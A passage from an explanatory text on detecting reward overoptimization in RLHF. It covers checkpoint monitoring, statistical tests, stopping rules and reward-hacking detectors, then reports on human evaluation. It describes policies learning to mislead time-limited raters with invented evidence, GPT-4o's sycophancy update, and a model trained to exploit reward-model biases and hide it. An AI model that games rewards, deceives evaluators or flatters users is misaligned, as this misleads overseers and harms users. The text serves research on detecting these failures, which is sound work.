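| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

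Gold scores declined after the peak at every size, and dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the policy saved at the peak of the run without dropout beat the late policies trained with dropout, so a developer with access to the stronger judge would gain more from stopping early than from dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't find the peak.

The science gains at 8 billion parameters, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are the strongest result. The medical gains are harder to trust because nearly every setting had a single run. Yang and colleagues ran one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and its late gold score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The first score is three points above the run without dropout, and the second is no better than that run. Their refinement, Block Dropout, which removes criteria with similar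 wording together, calls for the same caution because its advantage over ordinary dropout was between 0.8 and 2.8 points, smaller than the difference between those two runs.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in a judge can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a judge's bias may grow as the answers change. They also report that at step 600 of the science run without dropout, the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected 43.4% of all graded criteria, while the reverse happened for 0.1%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. These look like real faults even if the stronger judge is unreliable.

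### Telling a reward failure from a policy that generalizes badly

When a policy does badly in a new setting, the cause may be a flawed reward model, or a policy that failed to apply what it learned from a sound one. Better comparisons help in the first case, and training on more varied prompts or environments helps in the second.

A cheap first step is to score the policy's outputs in the new setting with the frozen reward model and with an external measure. Raw scores mean nothing alone, so both should be compared with the scores of the starting policy's outputs on the same prompts. The table covers the cases where the reward model puts the trained policy two points above or two points below the starting policy:

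| Reward model's verdict | External measure's verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | Worse | The reward model overrates these outputs |
| 2 points worse | Worse | The policy generalizes badly, and the reward model detects it |
| 2 points worse | Better | The reward model underrates good outputs here |
| 2 points better | Better | Neither has failed on these prompts |

The second row shows only that the reward model is accurate on the outputs it scored. A new policy trained on it in the same setting might still learn the wrong behavior, as the relearners did. The stronger test is to train a relearner in the new setting, along with an oracle run where a true reward exists. If the relearner succeeds, the reward has transferred and the old policy caused the failure. If only the oracle run succeeds, the reward caused the failure. This second test was necessary in the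 two-goal grid, where the reward model's outputs were plainly wrong but the new policies were fine.

Yang and colleagues' results fit the first row, since the training judge's scores rose on the new prompts while the stronger judge's fell on the same answers. A policy that merely struggled with unfamiliar questions would have scored lower with both judges. However, only the training judge graded answers to the training prompts. Grading saved answers to a few hundred of those prompts with the stronger judge would show whether the shift in prompts contributed to the decline. If the stronger judge's scores also fell there, the decline would come from optimization and would have occurred without new prompts. If they held up, the shift would be part of the cause.

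### Choosing the shifts before training

Before testing, developers should list how the planned use differs from the training data and decide how large a drop in performance would rule out release. If they choose the shifts after seeing the results, they can pick ones that the reward model handles well. A company that will serve French customers should test in French, and the maker of a household robot should test it in floor plans that weren't in its training data.

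Paraphrasing a fixed set of responses, or asking new raters to judge them, changes one factor, so it can identify the cause of a failure. Testing on a different dataset is closer to deployment but changes many factors at once, so a bad result doesn't show what to fix.

Some of the most informative tests change a feature that always accompanied high reward in training. Michaud and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to drive by watching people. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the agent may learn to value braking when the light is on, although the light is never the reason for braking. A test could place an obstacle ahead of the car while the light is broken. The goal block and the Seaquest score display also happened to accompany high reward. For a language model, features to test include length, lists and particular phrases.

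The shifted test sets also must not be used to make choices during development. Le and colleagues chose the strength of ANCHOR's penalty on validation data from one source dataset and kept it fixed for all other datasets and models. But using HealthBench-Hard to decide when to stop training makes it a selection set. The peak of 31.2% is the highest of about 30 measurements, one every 20 steps, so it is partly due to luck, and an unbiased estimate needs a second set of prompts.

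## Tracking proxy reward and external quality during training

Yang and colleagues found the peaks in their medical and science runs because a stronger judge graded the policies every 20 steps. Ordinary training logs, which record only the proxy reward and the KL divergence, would not have shown them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) claims that developers often omit a separate evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint, when the policy's quality may have peaked much earlier.

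### What to record at each checkpoint

A useful log starts with a fixed set of held-out prompts and a list of steps at which to save the policy, both chosen before training. At each checkpoint the policy answers every prompt, and the developer takes five measurements:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Score the responses with the frozen reward model | Whether the optimizer is working |
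| KL divergence | Average over the responses, in nats per response | How far the policy has moved |
| External measure | Grade the responses by task success, people or an independent judge | Whether quality is rising |
| Length and style | Count words, lists, responses that hit the length limit and responses without a usable answer | Which feature the policy may be exploiting |
| Spread of scores | Sample several responses per prompt and take the standard deviation of their proxy rewards | Whether the scores still provide a training signal |

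All five measurements should come from the same responses. If the proxy reward comes from the training batch and the external measure from held-out prompts, a gap between them may only mean that one set of prompts is harder. The developer should also save the responses so that a better judge can regrade the whole run later.

The spread may shrink because the policy has stopped varying its responses or because the reward model is giving different responses the same score. Reading several responses to one prompt will often show which. Either way, the policy has little left to learn from, as happened on many prompts late in Chen and colleagues' run.

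### Steps and divergence as horizontal axes

Evaluations should plot proxy reward and external quality against training steps and, separately, against KL divergence. Suppose one run reaches its best quality at step 200 and another, with a lower learning rate, at step 400. Plotted against steps, the second run's reward model appears to tolerate twice as much optimization. If both peaks fall at a KL divergence of 12, the reward models tolerate the same amount, and the second run was just slower. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, which they could see only by comparing runs at equal KL divergence.

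Plotting quality against divergence alone can hide a decline. A run with a KL penalty may settle at a nearly constant divergence, so its later checkpoints cluster at one horizontal position and a steady loss of quality looks like scatter. Plotted against training steps, the same checkpoints form a falling line. The step axis also shows developers when to stop and how much computation that saves.

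### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, logged most of these quantities while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-written proxy was a weighted sum of the number of citations (1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3). They measured each feature relative to the starting policy's average and capped it at three standard deviations. Correctness did not affect the reward. Because the proxy wasn't learned, the experiment can't show how learned reward models fail, but logging a run with a learned reward involves the same measurement problems.

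The run had 476 steps. Sahoo and Shenk report three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions:

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 |

They then compared the policy before and after the whole run on 320 questions outside the training data. Accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, while the smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7.

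The length and format records indicate that accuracy fell because responses were cut off before the answer, although accuracy alone would suggest that the model had lost its legal knowledge. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the entire loss of accuracy. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions put the answer last. The proxy's reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allows, so the average response grew from 107 words to 193 and most responses hit the limit.

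On the questions it answered, the trained policy was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and on the smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell to one right answer out of five. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the policy learned to avoid committing to an answer or simply hit the length limit. Testing it with a higher limit would help to distinguish these explanations.

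The KL column has no stated unit. If the values are for whole responses, the inequality behind Wahi's bound implies that accuracy was within two points of the starting policy's at step 15 and within six at step 45. The two checkpoints could then differ by at most eight points, but the measured fall is 17. The values may instead be averages per token, which would make the divergence per response more than a hundred times larger. If they are for whole responses, much of the fall is sampling error, or the policy moved further on the held-out questions than on the training batches used to compute the KL values.

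### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk compute two measures of how far the proxy reward has diverged from the true reward. Both measures define the true reward as +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so they require labelled questions.

The rolling correlation is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of 128 responses. They expect a value near 1 from a healthy reward. In their run it hovered near 0 and finished at −0.020. This fairly shows that the proxy tracked correctness poorly, but it doesn't show when the problem began, because a score built from style features may be unrelated to correctness even before training. With 128 responses, a true correlation of zero produces readings of about ±0.09 by chance, so the dips below zero mean little. If no response in the window contains an answer, the correlation is undefined.

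The regret gap compares gains since the start of training:

regret gap = (gain in proxy reward) − α × (gain in true reward)

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. The measure is 0 when the two rewards have moved together, and it ended at 1.097 in Sahoo and Shenk's run. They estimate α from the first 10% of the run, assuming that the two rewards still move together then. This assumption is doubtful in their run, because accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333 during those 47 steps.

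Their true reward also reflects little of the collapse. Before training, the policy answered 50% of the 320 questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% wrongly, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 0.428 but true reward by only 0.065, because guessing and not answering both give an average reward of about zero. Unless α is large, a regret gap based on this reward is little more than the proxy's own gain.

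Sahoo and Shenk also tried a diagnostic score for how lawyerly a response looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and then saturated, because it depended mostly on length, which the proxy rewarded. They conclude that a diagnostic must not share its features with the proxy. Raw word counts and format rates are easier to interpret than a combined score like this.

### Five questions out of 84

Accuracy fell by five questions out of 84, or 6 points, between steps 15 and 30. If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of 84 questions, the difference would have a standard error of 7.7 points, larger than the fall. Sahoo and Shenk used the same 84 questions each time, which permits a more sensitive test. Even in the case most favourable to a real fall, where exactly five answers changed and all went from right to wrong, an unchanged policy would produce a result this lopsided 6% of the time, which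 misses the usual 5% threshold.

The proxy reward is no more reliable than the accuracy. It rose by 0.008 between the two steps, and each value comes from a single training batch of 32 responses to four prompts. The rise in proxy reward and the fall in accuracy over those 15 steps are probably both noise.

The 14-question fall from step 15 to step 45 is more convincing. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the later collapse was in the same direction. The decline on the 320 questions is beyond doubt. The trained policy missed 141 questions that the starting policy had answered correctly, and correctly answered four that the starting policy had missed.

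### What pairing saves

Before the run, a developer should calculate how many questions are needed. If each checkpoint is tested on separate questions and accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,570 questions per checkpoint. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real fall (80% power).

Asking the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the number, because a question that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for paired comparisons of accuracy, uses only the questions on which the two disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, derives the smallest difference that such a test detects with 80% power:

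detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of questions and d the share on which the checkpoints disagree. Separate samples near 50% accuracy correspond to d = 0.5. The formula gives:

| Questions at the two checkpoints | d | Questions needed to detect a 5-point fall | Smallest fall detectable with 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 0.50 | 1,570 | 22 points |
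| Same set, a third of results change | 0.33 | 1,050 | 18 points |
| Same set, a fifth change | 0.20 | 630 | 14 points |
| Same set, a tenth change | 0.10 | 310 | 10 points |

Pairing helps most when the policy changes few of its answers, but a language model that samples its responses can change an answer without having learned anything. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. An unchanged policy that answered each question twice would get one answer right and the other wrong on a third of them (second row of the table). Sahoo and Shenk also sampled their evaluation answers.

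The remedy is to grade several answers to each question and average them. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. This is easy when a program checks the answers but laborious when people do. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much responses vary, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase variance.

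Related questions give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, for example, contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error on real results was 1.62 points when he allowed for the repetition and 0.86 when he ignored it, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Paraphrases of the same prompts in a monitoring set likewise add less precision than new prompts would.

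### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to finish the run and keep the checkpoint with the highest external score. A patience rule saves computation by ending the run once the score has fallen a set number of times in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a patience rule that stops after two consecutive falls and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the external score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it improved to the end. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the stopping rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs and 1.5% of the improving ones. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off stopped only 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the improving ones, because the loss flattens in both.

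The error rates depend on how noisy the external score is. Near 50% accuracy, the noise in a score corresponds to a number of independent questions, so the simulation's settings translate into test sizes:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of questions | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
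| 0.05 | 100 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because every healthy run in the simulation keeps improving, while many real runs level off. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three successive scores fall in descending order one time in six, however small the noise. Over six evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is 52%. Stopping a flat run does little harm to the policy, but the stop doesn't prove overoptimization. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

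The computation saved also depends on how often the developer evaluates. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1% because few evaluations remained after the peak.

On the legal model, the rule would have stopped training at step 45 and returned the policy from step 15. That would have been the right decision, although one of the two declines it relied on was a drop of five questions.

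### The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test

The highest of many noisy scores, like the peak in Yang and colleagues' medical run, is partly luck, and the effect can be large. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers its own 100 questions. Each score then has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 averages about 59%, so a developer who reports it will claim a 9-point gain that doesn't exist. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions reduces this bias, because an easy or hard set affects them all, but the highest score is still partly due to lucky answers.

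Using more questions reduces this bias but leaves another. Selecting a checkpoint is a mild form of optimization against the external measure, so it favours whatever that measure overrates. If the judge model scores long answers too highly, the selected checkpoint will tend to write long answers. The pressure grows with the number of checkpoints compared, and a developer who compares 20 from each of ten training settings is picking the best of 200.

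To keep checkpoint selection from inflating the reported gain, developers usually split the held-out prompts into a monitoring set and a final set before training. They grade the monitoring set at every checkpoint and use it for stopping and tuning. They use the final set once, after choosing a checkpoint, to compare the chosen policy with the starting policy. If the gain is smaller on the final set, they should report the smaller figure. If they change the training after seeing the final results, that set becomes a second monitoring set, and the next claim needs new prompts.

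Using new prompts doesn't correct a judge's bias, so the final test should also use a different grader where possible, such as human raters if a judge model did the monitoring. Human raters make errors too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the judge model.

Sahoo and Shenk did not select a checkpoint, so this bias doesn't affect their 0.072. They drew the 320 questions separately from the training data but don't say whether any were among the 84. Any overlap would have mattered if they had used the 84 to choose when to stop.

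### Detecting divergence without labels

External grading at every checkpoint is expensive, so several groups have looked for warning signs in the policy's outputs, its internal state or its logs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model whose internal representation keeps what predicts preferences and discards the rest. They then monitor the policy as follows:

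1. Compute the representations of the starting policy's responses, with their average and their spread in each direction.
2. For each new response, compute the Mahalanobis distance from that average, which measures distance relative to the spread. In one dimension, a response three standard deviations away has a squared distance of 9.
3. Flag the response if the starting policy would produce a distance that large less than 1% of the time. The probability for a squared distance of 9 in one dimension is 0.27%, so that response counts as an outlier.
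4. Track the share of flagged responses, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

Across four language models, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the starting policy's responses, while normal ones stayed close. The evidence is mainly plots of this separation, without a false-alarm rate. GPT-4 labelled responses using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution and repetition, so it could label an unfamiliar exploit as normal.

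Like KL divergence, the method could also wrongly flag a policy that learned to write unusually good answers. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably match hacked responses, so a developer would need to train this special kind of reward model first.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups responses by their gradients, the parameter changes that each would cause in training. The method outperformed the baselines in three settings and detected hacking before it became common. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacked responses caught, drops once more than 90% of responses are hacked, because the grouping method tends to produce groups of similar size. A developer who first ran it late in training could therefore get a misleading result.

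Other detectors need examples of hacking, though not labels from the run itself. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on the internal activity of two models, one trained on ordinary data and one entirely on reward-hacking examples. It applies the monitor to models whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an AI agent the raw training logs and has it compare early and late checkpoints, because a single response may look fluent and the drift shows only over time. Each test run contains one planted bias, so the researchers know when the hacking began.

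*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a training run starts, when detectable hacking will begin. Its median error was 11.3% of the true onset time, and predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 across training recipes. These figures don't measure how often it raises false alarms on runs without hacking.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports precision and recall for a set of six detectors in games, simulated robots and grid tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of alarms were correct and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes. But two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward, so the combined system needs access to the true reward.

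The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common hacking is. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues cut the proportion of declining runs from 80% to 20% and kept the same stopping rule, the share of correct stops fell from 99.4% to 89.1%. Shihab and colleagues' detectors miss about 18 of every 100 hacked episodes, so external grading at the planned checkpoints is still needed when a detector raises no alarm.

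## Evidence from human judges and released products

People usually make the final check on a trained policy, since most of what a language model writes has no answer key. Their judgements are closer to what developers want than a gold reward model's scores are, but a policy can also learn to exploit human judges' weaknesses.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI ran an early human check on policies trained to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They then trained several policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths, to find out how far a policy could raise the score before the score stopped being useful. People compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

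The researchers normalized the reward model's scores so that writers' summaries of their own texts averaged zero. A policy's score therefore predicts how often people will prefer its summaries to the writers', and the researchers compared this prediction with people's actual choices. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people preferred the policy's summaries less often than predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

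One policy reached a KL divergence of 250, and its summaries are full of misspellings, strings of question marks and stock phrases such as "pls halp", though they still convey the gist of each post. The two policies behind the paper's main results had divergences of only 18 and 14. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on example summaries.

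These judgements were noisy. Labelers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves on only 73% of a sample of pairs. Random disagreement makes two policies look more alike than they are. If one policy's summaries are better in 70% of pairs, and judges pick the better summary 77% of the time, that policy wins 0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.23, or 61%, of the comparisons. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 11, but collecting more judgements will still make the result clear. Combining the choices of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

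Judges' standards can also drift during a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches some comparisons between two unchanging sources, the example-trained model and the post writers' own summaries. Judges preferred one source to the other at about the same rate throughout, so the check showed no sign of drift.

### Human approval as a proxy

Collecting more judgements doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose labelers liked summaries that copied from the text, while the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. In response, Stiennon's team trained its own labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

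Fresh human ratings can therefore show when a reward model misjudges what people approve of, as they did with the "pls halp" summaries. Because raters share people's tendency to approve of bad answers, their ratings can't reveal it, and researchers need tasks where they can measure approval and correctness separately.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In question answering, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In programming, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

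Researchers trained three policies with PPO. One question-answering policy used a reward model that had learned from human verdicts on question-answering arguments. The other used a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The programming policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with that reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

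The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the starting policy or the trained one. The study used 250 questions for each task, and no rater saw the same question twice.

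| Policy | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both the starting and the trained policy got wrong, so the rise there means that wrong outputs had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, raters judging the trained policy were right less than half the time.

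Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test that a rater wrote. The trained policy's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's. The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the starting policy's and used more convincing invented evidence.

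As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate and misled raters much less often, which suggests that the misleading behavior came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the cause

The reward used in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* may have been worse than a normal one. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the question-answering code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens before the policy saw it. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of the examples the shortened story no longer held enough information to answer the question, so the policy could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could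 judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the finding that accuracy fell slightly as the proxy reward rose. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when they switched to a newer language model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories, and had the policy reason before answering. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, while the choice of model or the reasoning step may explain why accuracy fell in the original setup.

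Their test covers one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human study. In the programming data, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the code's length limit, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They pointed out that many developers also cut long inputs, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is partly fair, since a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read and the raters had three. But the raters could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

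The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models this misleading, but it does not undermine the measurements of the raters. Regardless of why the policies learned to argue well for wrong answers, a developer who relied on approval from time-limited raters would have reported progress that had not happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar error reached a product that 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that pursue human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving their answers. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring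 the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is longer and describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, in a weighted sum. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

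Invented numbers show how changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than an honest one on the main signal. Three new signals each favour flattery by 1 point, and each takes 15% of the total weight from the main signal:

| New signals added | Weight of main signal | Flattering answer's total lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.275 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.050 |
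| 3 | 0.55 | +0.175 |

A test of any one signal, or any two, would find that training still favours honesty. With all three, it favours flattery.

Before the release, the company had several kinds of evidence:

- **Offline tests.** Scores on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, especially on tests of behaviour.
- **A user trial.** In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
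- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the user trial more weight than the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

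The user trial was a poor external measure of flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of ratings. If users tended to reward flattery, it would raise both the training reward and the trial's result.

Press reports differ from the company's account of what the expert review found. According to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished, users in the trials preferred a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the article, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, the expert review correctly identified the fault as sycophancy, and managers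 gave its warning too little weight.

The older version was also a flawed baseline. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another copy of the article, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had sycophancy problems. An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, so it can't detect a fault that both have to the same degree.

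OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and emphasize users' long-term satisfaction more in training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which its models started to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. A reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, reports company figures showing that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback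 loop in training spread the mentions to other settings.

Those percentages imply that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average non-Nerdy response. Breaking down the counts by personality pointed to the likely source, which an overall count could not have done. The habit did not appear as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. A single mention can be charming, so a rater who sees one answer has no reason to object. The problem is visible only across many answers.

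OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, the company's coding tool. The reward signal favoured something nobody wanted, but OpenAI's figures are word counts and don't measure whether answers became less useful.

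### What each source of evidence can catch

| Evidence | Faults it can catch | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on tasks with known answers | Approval that rises without correctness | Faults in open-ended conversation, where no answer key exists |
| User trials | Faults that users notice and dislike at once, on the prompts they really send | Faults that users enjoy, or that the old version shares |
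| Expert review | Odd habits and changes of tone that nobody wrote a test for | Errors that take long checking to find |
| Delayed outcomes | Harm that builds up over weeks of use | Anything a company must know before release |

Unlike laboratory studies, user trials show how an update affects the company's own users, with their own prompts and habits, because the company assigns those users to versions at random. The metrics are usually averages, however, which can hide rare harm. If an update makes answers 2 points better for 99% of users and 50 points worse for the other 1%, the average still rises by about 1.5 points. The behaviours that OpenAI lists, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, may do the most harm to a small group of users. A trial should therefore report results for at-risk users separately and include enough of them for a meaningful comparison.

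The experts in the GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 cases noticed faults that the metrics had missed. Wen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because developers who spot-check answers can be misled just as their raters can. Experts can catch some faults and miss others. Flattery and goblins are easy to see in an answer, but an expert with ten minutes may miss a subtle bug or an invented statistic. In Wen's question-answering task, the ground truth came from several people working without a time limit, so giving judges more time per answer may be the most useful way to improve human evaluation.

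Expert review is hard to evaluate on released models because nobody knows which faults the reviewers should have found. Anthropic's auditing game avoids this problem by planting the fault. Researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, and four human teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that other groups can test their own methods. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted fault did little better than chance on their own misleading policies.

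Delayed outcomes, such as whether people still think a month later that the advice was good, can correct the error that comes from asking for approval straight after a pleasing answer, but they can also repeat it. Users came back more often to HH, the flattering model, so a company that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would have preferred it. A better measure would track something other than product use, such as whether a decision the user discussed with the chatbot turned out well.

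### Why released cases seldom show the cause

Restoring the old GPT-4o provided good evidence that the update had made the model more sycophantic. But it reversed every change in the update at once, so it doesn't show whether the ratings, the memory changes, the fresher data or their combination was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts reports a training run without the new reward signal. OpenAI also chooses what to publish about its training, and outsiders can't check the rest.

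The goblin case gives better evidence of cause because the mentions were concentrated in one personality with its own reward signal. But OpenAI both removed that signal and filtered the training data, so a later fall in goblin mentions can't be attributed to either change alone.

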